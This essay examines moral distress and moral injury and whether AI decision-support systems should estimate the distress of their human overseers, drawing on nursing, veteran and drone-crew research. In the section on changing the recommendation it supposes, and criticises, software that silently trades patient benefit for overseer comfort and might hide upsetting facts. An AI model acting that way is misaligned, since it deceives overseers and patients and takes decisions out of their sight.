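# Should AI Systems Model the Moral Distress of Their Human Overseers?

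## What are moral distress and moral injury?

Moral distress and moral injury are what people suffer after taking part in something they believe is wrong, or after failing to stop it. The first term comes from nursing and the second from the treatment of war veterans. They bear on AI because many systems leave the final decision to a person. In decision support, software recommends or ranks options, and a human overseer must approve, correct or veto the recommendation and live with the result. An AI system could in principle estimate beforehand how heavily a decision will weigh on its overseer. Whether it should depends partly on what moral distress and moral injury consist of.

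Suppose an intensive care physician on a night shift has one free bed and two patients who need it. The hospital's triage software ranks the first patient higher. She sees no reason to overrule the ranking and approves it. The second patient dies before morning. The hospital reviews the case and finds that everyone followed the protocol and the software worked as intended, but the physician may still think about the second patient for years. *Moral Injury Beyond Burnout* (Bornemann-Cimenti, Szilagyi and colleagues, 2026) begins with much the same situation, without the software, in which two referrals arrive within minutes of each other, only one bed is free, and the decision can't wait for complete information.

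### Moral distress

The ethicist Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book on nursing. As Jameton (2017) recalls in *What Moral Distress in Nursing History Could Suggest about the Future*, he was responding to stories that nurses told in his classes. A common one concerned suctioning the airways of patients who had spent weeks on a ventilator and would not leave hospital alive. The nurses found the procedure painful to inflict and thought it futile, but their position required them to do it.

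His definition requires psychological distress, a constraint on action, and knowledge of the right thing to do. Critics have questioned all three. The distress may just be guilt or regret. The nurse may have more freedom to act than they think, and may firmly believe something is right without knowing that it is.

That last doubt matters for the physician, who did not know that the second patient should have had the bed and still doesn't. By Jameton's definition, she therefore had no moral distress when she approved the ranking, however wretched she felt. Forster, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and psychometric validation of a German version*, note that some use a broader definition, under which any ethically challenging situation can produce moral distress. That definition would cover her case. Joan McCarthy and a co-author defend the narrower one because it draws attention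 to the social and political conditions that limit what health professionals can do. A workable middle course is to define moral distress as the strain of being part of something one believes is wrong, classically, but not necessarily, because of constraints one cannot remove.

### Moral injury

Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston for twenty years, found that many suffered less from memories of danger than from what their own leaders had done. In *Moral Injury*, Shay (2014) defines moral injury as occurring only when someone who holds legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation.

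Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009), in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, included the sufferer's own conduct as a possible cause. They defined potentially injurious experiences as "perpetrating, failing to prevent, bearing witness to, or learning about" acts that violate deeply held moral beliefs. Shay accepts this as a second form of moral injury and gives an example he heard at a military conference. A Marine sniper at Fallujah found the enemy sniper who had been hitting his unit, and saw through his scope that the man had a baby strapped to his chest. The Marine understood that the rules of engagement and the law of war permitted the shot. He fired and saw the round land. Like the physician, he did what his role required and broke no rule.

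Litz and colleagues also proposed a working model of how the injury develops. The act clashes with what the person believes about right and wrong and about their own goodness, and they look for an explanation. If they blame the circumstances (there was only one bed that night), they can come to terms with the event. If they blame a permanent flaw in their character, they feel shame, expect rejection and withdraw from other people, including those who might have shown them that they could still do good and were still accepted. The longer this goes on, the more convinced they become that they are beyond forgiveness.

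An event of this kind does not injure everyone who goes through it. Litz and Kerig (2019), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Moral Injury*, therefore insist on calling the exposure a "potentially morally injurious event" and reserve "moral injury" for lasting harm. The survey behind *The role of measurement in moral injury care* (2026) supports this distinction. Among 645 combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders who had been through such an event, about three quarters had minimal symptoms, a fifth had moderate symptoms and 5.1% had severe symptoms.

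### Guilt, shame, regret and betrayal

The physician might feel guilt or shame, among other things, and these lead to different behaviour. Guilt is a painful feeling about a particular act, and it often moves people to make amends. Shame is a judgment on the whole self, and people who feel it tend to hide. Drawing on earlier research, Litz and colleagues regard shame as more damaging than guilt and perhaps more central to moral injury.

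Regret is broader than guilt, since people can regret an outcome without having done anything wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for the regret of someone who has caused a harm, even blamelessly. Litz and Kerig give a fitting example, in which a person opens a car door at the wrong moment and injures a child on a bicycle. They class this chance event as potentially injurious to the person who opened the door, so being blameless does not guarantee protection.

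People who are betrayed, especially by those in authority, are more likely to feel anger and resentment than guilt. The physician could come to feel this way about the managers who left the unit with one bed, or who bought the software.

Clinicians also have to judge whether guilt fits the facts. In the clinical review *Moral Injury*, Mattson, King and colleagues (2026) contrast the exaggerated guilt common in depression with guilt that is reasonable and proportionate. They treat proportionate guilt as the sign of a working conscience and warn that therapists who try to argue it away may invalidate a patient's moral insight.

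### Neighbouring conditions

A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Fear drives the disorder's typical symptoms, but the physician was safe all night. Litz and Kerig add that one diagnostic symptom of PTSD is exaggerated or misplaced blame, whereas a morally injured person may be blaming the right party. There is also some evidence that the symptoms differ. In the studies of Vietnam veterans that Litz and colleagues reviewed, exposure to atrocities was associated with intrusive memories and avoidance but not with hyperarousal, the state of constant alertness typical of PTSD. Shay partly disagrees, reporting that betrayal by leaders mobilised his patients' bodies as much as a physical attack would have.

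In practice, moral injury overlaps heavily with post-traumatic stress and depression. Of the 33 people with severe moral injury symptoms in *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, only three scored in the normal range for post-traumatic stress and depression. Moral injury is not a recognised mental disorder, and Litz and Kerig concede that existing diagnoses may turn out to be enough to cover it.

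Burnout is a state of exhaustion, detachment and reduced accomplishment that sets in when a job demands more than a person can cope with. Rest and a lighter workload are sensible remedies. According to Bornemann-Cimenti and colleagues, a clinician with moral injury may instead need acknowledgement that a wrong occurred and assurance that conditions will change. The physician's hospital would find it difficult to offer these because it has just concluded that nothing went wrong.

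### Do distress and injury lie on one continuum?

Litz and Kerig place moral frustration, moral distress and moral injury on a single scale. Remote or ongoing wrongs cause frustration, more personal ones cause distress, and the rarest and gravest cause injury. In their account, people in moral distress may lose sleep, but they recover and the experience does not define them, whereas moral injury changes how people see themselves. In *Addressing clinician moral distress*, Palmer, Mccullough and colleagues (2023) describe distress as a distinct construct that is also a precursor of injury. Bornemann-Cimenti and colleagues distinguish the two largely by how long they last. Distress may lift when the constraint causing it is removed, while injury persists, but repeated distress can leave a residue that builds up. They add that the boundaries remain contested.

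Litz and Kerig report a rival view from the psychologist Jacob Farnsworth and colleagues, who hold that the injury lies in a failure to cope with moral emotions, however strong or weak, and who worry about turning normal reactions to moral conflict into a medical condition. Litz and Kerig suggest testing whether people's ways of coping account for the link between event and injury, particularly when those people had little choice or control. If severity determines the injury, the features of a decision provide much of the information needed to forecast harm. But if coping determines it, two overseers who approve the same recommendation may fare quite differently, and a description of the case will not show which of them is at risk.

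Part of the dispute is about what the terms mean. Litz and Kerig's examples of events that cause moral distress include infidelity and stealing intellectual property. Jameton would not have applied the term to these cases, because nobody constrained the wrongdoer.

### How researchers measure them

The main instrument for moral distress in hospitals is the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, which Epstein, Whitehead and colleagues, in *Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress*, developed from an older scale. It lists 27 situations. For each one, respondents rate how often it happens to them, from 0 (never) to 4 (very frequently), and how much it distresses them, also from 0 to 4. The score for the item is the product of the two ratings, and the total is the sum of the products:

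total = (f₁ × d₁) + (f₂ × d₂) + … + (f₂₇ × d₂₇)

Here f is frequency and d is distress, so an item can score at most 16 and the whole questionnaire at most 27 × 16 = 432.

One item concerns patient care that suffers from a lack of resources, equipment or bed capacity. A physician who encounters this fairly often (3) and finds it very distressing (4) scores 3 × 4 = 12. In *Characterizing Moral Injury and Distress in US Military Surgeons*, a study of surgeons who had deployed to Afghanistan and Iraq, the median for this item was 6 and the mean total was 104.1. Forster and colleagues found a mean total of 106.9 among German intensive care nurses, with individual totals ranging from 3 to 325. It is hard to say whether such totals are high because, as *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* points out, researchers have no agreed benchmark.

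Because the measure multiplies frequency by distress, a rare and devastating situation (1 × 4) scores the same as a constant and mildly unpleasant one (4 × 1). If the physician has lost a patient this way once, and rates the frequency at 1 and the distress at 4, the event adds only 4 points out of a possible 432, even if it was the worst night of her career. The measure suits strain that builds up steadily on a ward, but it is a poor guide to the weight of a single decision.

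Moral injury scales differ in whether they measure events or symptoms. The Moral Injury Events Scale, which William Nash and colleagues published in 2013, mainly measures events. Its nine statements cover experiences such as acting against one's own moral code or being betrayed by trusted leaders. Some also cover whether the respondent is troubled by what happened, so the score reflects a little of the reaction as well as the exposure. The Moral Injury Outcome Scale measures symptoms. A research consortium developed it to measure the harm such events leave behind, and its 14 statements deal with shame and broken trust.

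A third questionnaire, the Moral Injury and Distress Scale, combines the two. Respondents first describe a specific event and then rate 18 possible reactions to it over the past month, each from 0 to 4. A total of 27 or more indicates probable moral injury. Some respondents have trouble with the first step. In *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, two of the researchers read the descriptions and discarded 279 because they were too vague to classify or were about matters such as unmet personal goals.

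Counting events is a poor way to find the people who need help, because most people who experience such an event do not develop serious problems. All these questionnaires are also retrospective, and none was designed to predict how a decision will affect someone who has not yet made it.

### Why overseers are at risk

An overseer is formally responsible for outcomes that he or she only partly controls. The physician's name is on the approval, although she could not create a second bed and had only minutes to judge a ranking whose workings she may not have understood.

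The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). In her account, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a wider system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information, in a badly designed control room, at a plant whose managers had put up with faulty equipment for weeks. Newspapers blamed human error.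 The presidential commission described systemic problems, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

Devitt (2022) applies the idea to people who work with military AI, and uses as a warning the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone. In the year before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and the car sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Only the driver was held criminally liable. Devitt distinguishes two harms to someone in the driver's position: other people may blame them unfairly, and they may blame themselves and suffer moral injury.

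Elish studied accidents and press coverage, not the mental health of operators, so the step from public blame to private injury is an inference. It is plausible because the overseer's position combines several known routes to injury. Bornemann-Cimenti and colleagues describe clinicians who, in a single episode, are formally responsible for a decision, watch its consequences at the bedside, and feel that the institution left them no acceptable alternative. Devitt cites another author's opposing argument that humanlike machines may make the people who work with them feel less responsible for how a task turns out and more willing to use the machine as a scapegoat.

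## What would it mean for an AI system to model an overseer's distress?

A distress estimate is a system's prediction of how much moral distress a decision will cause an overseer. Suppose the triage software in the physician's hospital could produce one. It would use facts about the decision (two patients, one bed, a few minutes to choose) and perhaps about her, such as how many similar rankings she has approved this month. It would then return a score, such as 7 out of 10. The accuracy of such a score is an empirical question, but even a perfectly accurate one would be useful or harmful depending on what the hospital did with it. It could be used in four main ways.

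| Use of the estimate | What it affects | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a system before deployment | Whether an organisation adopts the system, and in what form | Designers, buyers and safety staff, as an average over many overseers |
| Exposure routing | Who handles which case or image | The scheduling software and usually a supervisor |
| Showing the estimate to the overseer | What the overseer knows before or after deciding | The overseer, and nobody else unless the organisation keeps a record |
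| Changing the recommendation | Which option the system ranks first | Possibly nobody, since the overseer may see only the final ranking |

Of these uses, only changing the recommendation lets the overseer's feelings directly affect the advice about the patient, and it is the use the overseer is least likely to notice.

### Assessing a system before deployment

A hospital can find out how triage software affects physicians before any patient is involved. It could run simulated night shifts in which several physicians approve or overrule the software's rankings, and interview them afterwards to learn about the system rather than any one physician.

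Devitt has written questions for such interviews. She starts from the view that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they were free to make it, understood the situation and were capable of acting on their intentions. Researchers can already measure how well operators understand a situation, so she covers the rest by adding questions to the critical decision method, an established protocol in which an interviewer takes someone through a decision point by point. Her questions cover responsibility, agency and capability. Interviewees identify the points at which they did and did not feel responsible, and explain how they worked out who or what was responsible. One instruction is "Describe precisely when you no longer felt responsible." They then go through the decision again, describing first how free they felt to apply their own considerations and then how capable they felt.

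The physician might answer that she felt responsible throughout but stopped feeling free once the ranking appeared, because overruling it required a written justification she had no time to write. Feeling responsible but not free is close to Jameton's original description of moral distress, so her answer should worry the hospital. Shortening the justification form might be enough to fix the problem.

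Devitt expects the answers to reveal gaps in training and faults in the interface, and perhaps to predict whom a later inquiry would blame. She does not convert the answers into a distress score, and she leaves the prediction of psychological effects to future research.

Experiments can also compare designs directly. *Don't blame me* (2026) examined decision support that restricts what overseers can do, which is one way to guard against lapses of attention. An AI system left participants with six, four, two or only one option, and the researchers studied how morally responsible the participants felt, particularly when the system was wrong. Participants' judgments about the responsibility of the AI and its developer did not change with the number of options. A hospital could run the same comparison on two versions of its triage software, but it would also need to measure distress, because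 a design that makes physicians feel less responsible may have done so by detaching them from their patients.

Devitt also recommends an AI scorecard that a workplace safety regulator in New South Wales developed. It covers risks to workers from the first idea for a system to its use. The experts and employers the researchers consulted expected AI's greatest effects on workers to be psychological, but the researchers found little evidence that organisations planned for effects beyond the change they intended.

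Testing is worthwhile partly because it is unclear whether AI lightens or adds to an overseer's burden. Umlauf, Remley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, call for urgent research into whether decision support could reduce moral injury among medical responders who triage large numbers of casualties. They note that remote expert advice already reduces stress and uncertainty among inexperienced staff, and suggest that AI could be the next step.

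Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* that operators of autonomous weapons may feel responsible for what the weapons do even when the machine makes the final decision, just as a commander feels responsible for what Marines do once they are out of reach. He is responding to writers who expect these weapons to spare soldiers from moral injury. He also cites bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their robots and in some cases held something like a funeral when one was destroyed. His argument is theoretical, and grieving for a robot is different from feeling guilty about what it did. Still, developers ought to test any assumption that an autonomous weapon will cause its operator no distress. Alexander wants chaplains and clinicians with expertise in moral injury to join the policy discussion before, during and after deployment.

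### Exposure routing

Drone crews, image analysts and content moderators often work in teams, so a supervisor or software has to decide who looks at what. Exposure routing means distributing disturbing cases or images among staff so that no one handles too many.

Devitt's version of this idea depends on an ideal of moral engagement modeled on Aristotle's account of virtue as a mean between two vices. At one extreme, operators become detached and lose their sense of responsibility. At the other is the "extreme moral witness", who feels intensely connected to the people on the screen and finds that harming them conflicts with deeply held beliefs. Devitt wants operators to feel responsible without being injured. She leaves it to each country and its armed forces to decide how much of a target's humanity an operator should experience, but she thinks it negligent to build the interface without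 deciding.

Devitt borrows her methods from social media moderation. AI could assess the damage after a strike so that people have to look at less of it. It could also limit disturbing footage by severity or length, or share it out so that the team witnesses everything but no member sees a disproportionate amount. Team members could then talk about what they saw, which she says is known to help people recover from post-traumatic stress.

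Her scale runs from too little felt responsibility to too much, so it leaves out a kind of moral injury that she describes elsewhere in the chapter. Soldiers who feel let down by how their own side wages war don't feel too much responsibility, and cutting ten seconds from the footage wouldn't help restore their trust.

Routing software needs some measure of exposure. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) proposes one for the moderators of online communities. In its simulations, each reported post has a toxicity value, which a machine learning classifier could supply, and each moderator has a personal threshold above which a post counts as toxic. The researchers then count how many toxic posts each moderator handles in total and the most they handle in a row.

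Suppose five posts arrive with toxicity values of 0.7, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. For a moderator with a threshold of 0.6, four count as toxic, including three in a row. For a moderator with a threshold of 0.8, only two count as toxic, and they are not consecutive. Software that only minimised the total count would keep sending the worst posts to the moderator with the higher threshold, so it would also need to limit each person's share.

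*On the Design of Strategic Task Recommendations for Sustainable Crowdsourcing-Based Content Moderation* (2021) notes that existing task recommendation systems used workers' ratings, preferences and cognitive abilities but did not directly account for their mental state. It models the alternative as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The system recommends a task, and the worker either accepts it or picks a different one, so a moderator who has had enough for the day can refuse the recommendation regardless of what the system has calculated.

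Both proposals deal with disturbing content, which is only one source of moral distress. A post has the same toxicity value whatever the moderator does about it. The physician saw nothing unusual on her screen that night, but she remained troubled by having approved the ranking. If she was the only physician on shift, she could not have passed the decision to a colleague.

### Adaptive autonomy

Work can also move from a person to a machine. In adaptive autonomy, a system adjusts how much it does by itself based on its estimate of the operator's mental state. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes how this works for people who supervise swarms of drones. Sensors record signals such as the operator's brain activity, heart rate variability, breathing and eye movements, and software uses them to estimate workload or fatigue. If the estimate suggests that the operator is overloaded,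 the swarm takes over some of the tasks.

Longo wrote the report for STEADFAST, a Dutch research project on drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services. According to Tilburg University, the project runs from December 2024 to December 2029 and uses data on operators' cognitive load to train its systems.

Such systems estimate workload and fatigue, not guilt. An operator can be overloaded without doing anything wrong, or do something unforgivable on a quiet shift with a steady pulse. Guilt may also come later. The physician could hardly have felt guilty before the second patient died, and by then a sensor that monitored her only during the decision would have stopped recording.

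Handing more of the decision to the machine would not necessarily prevent guilt. Longo reports that operators can feel remorse even when they have broken no procedure and nobody holds them formally responsible. The report therefore treats moral injury as something organisations should check for when evaluating these systems, separately from the signals that trigger a change in autonomy.

Adaptive autonomy is still the closest working model for a system that infers how a person is doing and rearranges their work in response. Longo warns that operators may not know why the swarm has taken over a task or how the software has interpreted their bodily signals, and recommends that they be able to understand and contest each change. If a system began sending an overseer's difficult cases to a colleague, the overseer would have the same reason to ask why. Longo also thinks managers may reuse such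 data when deciding on promotions or discipline, and they could abuse a stored distress estimate in the same way.

### Showing the estimate to the overseer

The triage software could display its score of 7 beside the ranking. The number alone would not help the physician much. It would be more useful with a note that many physicians find this kind of decision hard to live with, and a button to call a colleague. She could then share the decision or arrange to talk about it in the morning.

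A score that appears before she decides may also influence her choice. If the screen shows a 7 for giving the bed to one patient and a 2 for giving it to the other, she in effect has a second ranking, based on her feelings instead of their needs. The score may change her anticipated guilt, which is the guilt she expects to feel if she chooses a given option. She might have expected to cope until she saw a high score. If the score appears only after she has decided, it can't affect what happens to these two patients, and she can treat it purely as an offer of support.

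A hospital could let its physicians choose how much to see of their own distress scores. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) describes prototype software that gives patients a similar choice. It helps decide when a terminally ill patient should move to hospice care. At each step the patient chooses how much information to receive, and can ask for the recommendation without the probability of death behind it. The software keeps no identifiable data. If the hospital also kept no record of the distress scores, each physician would be the only person to see hers.

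### Letting the estimate change the recommendation

Suppose a patient could have either of two treatments. Option A works better but is harrowing to carry out, and the overseer will have to be there. Option B is gentler and less effective. After allowing for pain and side effects, the system puts the benefit to the patient at 10 for option A and 8 for option B. It predicts that A will cause the overseer 6 units of distress and B only 1. It then ranks the options by this formula:

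score = benefit − w × distress

The weight w determines how much the overseer's distress counts. If w is 0, the system considers only the patient, and A wins by 10 to 8. If w is 0.3, A still wins, by 8.2 to 7.7. If w is 0.5, B wins by 7.5 to 7. The change comes where the scores are equal:

10 − 6w = 8 − w, so w = 0.4

Once w exceeds 0.4, the system recommends B. The overseer avoids 5 units of distress, and the patient loses 2 units of benefit. Neither will know this has happened unless someone discloses the formula.

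Somebody also has to choose w, which means deciding how much patient benefit to give up to avoid one unit of the overseer's distress. The result also depends on the forecast. If A would have caused only 4 units of distress, then at w = 0.5 it should have scored 8 and beaten the alternative's 7.5, so the patient loses out because of a prediction error. Software could also lower the distress figure by hiding upsetting facts about option A, which raises the separate problem of manipulation.

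### Guilt aversion

Economists use a formula of much the same shape to describe how people behave. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, model people who care about their own material payoff but dislike letting others down. If Ann makes a choice that affects Bob, the simplest version is:

Ann's utility = Ann's payoff − θ × (what Bob expected − what Bob got)

Here θ is Ann's sensitivity to guilt, and the part in brackets counts as zero if Bob gets at least what he expected. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prefer a version in which Ann feels guilty only about the part of the shortfall that she could have prevented, since she can't be guilty of what others did. Both versions lead her to the same choices, because the part she could not have prevented is the same whatever she does. By this standard the physician should not feel guilty that there was only one bed, though people sometimes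 do feel guilty about things they could not have prevented.

One of their examples shows how avoiding guilt can harm the person one fears letting down. Ann chooses for Bob between a safe option that pays him $5 and a risky one that has an equal chance of paying him $12 or nothing. Her own payoff is the same in every case. The risky option is better for Bob, paying $6 on average. Suppose he expects her to choose it, and so expects $6. If she does, he has an even chance of getting $6 less than he expected, so his expected shortfall is $3. If she switches to the safe option, his shortfall is certain but only $1. If Ann is at all sensitive to guilt, she will switch, leaving Bob $1 worse off on average. Software that tried to minimise an overseer's guilt could similarly steer medical decisions towards treatments that seldom disappoint and away from some that do more good overall.

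Battigalli and Dufwenberg also define "guilt from blame", in which Ann minds how much Bob thinks she meant to let him down. In their example, two people could each steal from a third, who would not be able to tell which of them had done it. Because suspicion would be divided between them, someone who minds only blame would steal where someone who feels simple guilt may hold back. Confusing the two kinds of guilt could make a distress estimate wrong. The physician's hospital reviewed the case and cleared her. If she minded only blame, that should have ended her guilt, but on the simple version of the model the review makes no difference to it.

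The model takes θ as given and offers no way to measure it in a particular person. A system that applied the model to the physician would have to infer her sensitivity to guilt and what she believed the second patient had expected. In the model, Ann weighs her own guilt against her own payoff, whereas in the example of the two treatments a developer or a hospital chooses w on the overseer's behalf.

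### Regret-based decision support

An alternative to inferring what people will feel is to ask them. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) considers a physician who must decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. The physician rates how much they would regret failing to give a treatment the patient needed (the regret of omission) and how much they would regret giving one the patient did not need (the regret of commission). Each rating runs from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret they could feel).

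Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. The expected regret from not treating is p × omission, and the expected regret from treating is (1 − p) × commission. The physician should be indifferent when the two are equal, and solving for p gives the threshold for treatment:

threshold = 1 / (1 + regret of omission / regret of commission)

If the physician answers 60 and 30, omission is twice as bad as commission, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. The physician should treat any patient whose probability of disease is at least that high. In their later work on hospice care, Tsalatsanis and colleagues give the example of a patient who thinks missing out on it would be nine times worse than an unnecessary referral. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

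The software never predicts how anyone will feel. The person who supplies the numbers knows what they are for and can change them. People can misjudge their future regret, but the mistake is then their own. When a system infers an overseer's distress, the overseer may not know that the estimate exists.

Stated regret also has a different role from the distress score in the two-treatment example. Tsalatsanis and colleagues equate the regret of omission with the benefit that a sick patient loses by going untreated, and the regret of commission with the harm that unnecessary treatment does. Their equations are identical to those of an earlier method that does not mention regret. The questions about regret are therefore a way to find out how bad each mistake would be, and in principle the patient gives up nothing to spare the physician's feelings. In practice, physicians who dread being blamed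 for a missed cancer may give a higher number for omission, so that their own distress affects the result.

The recommendation also depends on whose regret goes into the formula. The 2010 paper gives the example of two physicians whose patient has a 20% chance of prostate cancer. One rates the regret of omission at 50 and of commission at 10, which gives a threshold of just under 17%, so he considers a biopsy. The other rates them at 70 and 60, which gives a threshold of 46%, so he advises against it. The hospice software largely avoids this dependence on the physician by relying on an interview with the patient or a surrogate. As of 2011, its developers had not yet tested it in a randomised trial.

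Tsalatsanis and colleagues also ask how much error a decision maker would tolerate. One of the imaginary physicians, thinking of 20 patients who need a biopsy, would accept missing one, or 5%. The method treats two strategies as equivalent if their expected regret differs by less than the tolerable amount. A designer could adapt this idea so that the overseer's distress only breaks ties. Suppose the patient, who bears any loss, is willing to give up 5% of option A's benefit of 10, which is 0.5. A gentler treatment with a benefit of 9.8 could then be chosen because it is easier on the overseer, but option B, with a benefit of 8, could not.

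## How much distress do drone crews suffer, and what predicts it?

Of the groups whose mental health has been studied in any depth, military drone crews are the most similar to people who oversee AI systems. They know a situation only through screens and machine-processed data, take part in a decision that may kill someone, and watch what follows.

Campo's *Distance in War* explains how a strike works on the MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper, two armed drones that US Air Force crews control from bases in the United States. The pilot gathers details of the target from the unit the drone is supporting, plans the attack, waits for final permission and releases the weapon. The sensor operator keeps the camera on the target, looks for anything else the strike might hit and, if necessary, guides the missile with a laser. Both crew members watch the video throughout the strike.

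Like a drone crew, the physician who approved the triage ranking worked from a screen and found out what happened to the second patient. But she approved a software recommendation, whereas a drone crew takes orders from people and fires the weapon itself. Findings about crews therefore apply best to overseers who see the harm and feel that they caused it.

Devitt accepts in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) that most remote pilots develop neither moral injury nor PTSD, although she worries about both in people who work with military AI.

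### Reactions to a first kill

Campo, an Air Force officer with operational drone experience, interviewed 111 crew members from 13 squadrons. All of them had killed by remote control. Nearly three-quarters said they had reacted emotionally to their first kill, and about a third reported negative emotions. Nearly a quarter had both positive and negative emotions about the same strike, most often satisfaction at protecting troops on the ground and unease at taking a life. In all, 94% reported an emotional, social or cognitive reaction.

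Some reactions took time to develop. One crew member saw the body when the camera zoomed in and could not stop picturing it. About four days later, the crew member began thinking about a child growing up without a father, and after two weeks broke down and sought help. A questionnaire given on the night of the strike would have missed most of this.

Pride counts as an emotional response, so a response is not necessarily an injury. One person who would rather not kill again told Campo "I don't feel guilty about what I did". The interviewees were relying on memory and talking to an officer of their own service. Campo had no comparable data on snipers or the crews of manned aircraft, so he could not say whether killing by drone is easier or harder on people than killing in those roles.

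Surveys of symptoms produce much lower figures. In an Air Force survey of 1,084 drone operators, 4.3% had symptoms of PTSD. *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* (Enemark) contrasts this with rates of 10% to 18% among returning military personnel. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) cites other Air Force surveys in which 6.2% met the symptom criteria for PTSD and 10.7% reported a high level of distress. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports questionnaire results from 41 Israeli drone operators, 78% of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were significantly below the cut-offs for a diagnosis, but a few of them could still have been in serious distress.

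Exhaustion is more common. Campo cites a 2011 Air Force study in which 14% to 26% of crew members were emotionally exhausted, mainly because of shift work and long hours. Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator, says in the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* that experienced operators might have to stay at the controls indefinitely after a shift of eight to 12 hours if an important mission needed them. A system trained to predict general distress among drone crews might mostly identify people who need sleep.

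### Which events weigh most?

In a separate set of interviews, 74 Predator and Reaper crew members described their emotional reactions to weapon strikes. The researchers tested roughly a dozen factors that might explain negative reactions, including age, past deployments, number of strikes, familiarity with the target and whether the video was high-definition. Only two made a significant difference. Crew members were 1.91 times as likely to report negative reactions if they had witnessed civilian casualties (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), and 1.94 times as likely if they had witnessed unintended damage to things other than people (1.14 to 3.29).

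These intervals are wide. If 30 out of 100 crew members who never saw a civilian casualty had a negative reaction, a relative risk of 1.91 would mean about 57 out of 100 among those who did see one, but the interval is consistent with anything from 33 to 98. Testing many factors also makes false positives more likely. If none of 11 independent factors mattered, the chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%.

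Campo's results make it less likely that the other study's finding was due to chance. In his interviews, crews responded most strongly to missions that endangered friendly ground forces and to missions that caused or nearly caused collateral damage. But the two studies drew on the same small community, and some people may have taken part in both.

Campo also found that former fighter and bomber pilots reported negative emotions after 10% of first kills, compared with 44% for pilots who had flown transport or reconnaissance aircraft, but the differences between backgrounds were not statistically significant. Crew members who had felt psychologically unprepared to kill were more likely to react badly. Those whose squadrons did not usually socialise after a mission were more than three times as likely to report negative emotions after a first strike. Socialising may have helped crews, or squadrons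 with fewer problems may have socialised more.

Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) studied moral injury itself in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*. About 370 active-duty drone personnel reported how often they had encountered 16 types of remote combat event and how well their colleagues and leaders supported them. They also completed the Moral Injury Events Scale, which gave four outcomes, an overall score and separate scores for witnessing wrongs, committing them and being betrayed. The researchers ran one analysis for each combination of event, kind of support and outcome, making 128 in total (16 × 2 × 4).

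The researchers measured the strength of each effect with a statistic called partial eta squared:

partial η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

If exposure to an event accounted for 6 units of variation and 94 remained unexplained, the result would be 0.06. They class 0.01 as weak, 0.06 as moderate and 0.14 as strong.

On average, moral injury was about twice as strongly related to exposure to combat events as to social support. Events that involved non-combatants or a sense of responsibility had especially large effects, particularly on the witnessing score. Support, especially from leaders, was related mainly to betrayal. A crew member with a good commander may therefore feel less betrayed but still be just as distressed by a civilian's death.

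Support could also soften the effect of a bad event. Tests of this were significant two to three times as often as chance would predict, but the effects were weaker and more complicated. Sometimes support appeared to protect people, and sometimes its effect changed as exposure increased. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that people may become more afraid of disappointing coworkers they value, or those with the most injurious experiences may already have left.

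The 128 analyses reuse the same people and overlapping scores, so they are far from 128 independent pieces of evidence. The scale also mainly records events, so people who often see non-combatants hurt are likely to agree that they have witnessed wrongs. The strongest link may therefore come partly from asking about the same experience twice.

Even so, all three studies point to harm to bystanders as a major source of distress. Nobody knows before a strike whether it will kill a civilian, so a system that estimated distress in advance would have to use the probability of such a death. Its estimate could be no better than its forecast of whether the strike would kill a civilian.

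### What do the Army's medical records show?

The largest study points the other way. Nelson and colleagues analysed the records of 678,548 enlisted US Army soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014, of whom 2,856 worked as drone operators at some point. Over an average of about two and a half years, 3.26% of the operators received a diagnosis of PTSD, compared with 6.87% of the other soldiers. (Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, give the operators' rate as 8.2%, which does not match the original paper.)

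The operators were younger on average, had served for less time and had higher aptitude scores. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, operators without a diagnosis went on to receive one at a 34% lower rate than other soldiers did (hazard ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.80). Operators were also 35% less likely to be screened for PTSD. The 178 who were screened scored about the same as other soldiers after adjustment.

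The researchers also adjusted the 34% figure for screening results. Because a high score is itself a sign of PTSD, this adjustment removes part of any real difference in symptoms. The comparison group included soldiers who had fought on the ground, so operators could have had less PTSD than that group and still have suffered from their work.

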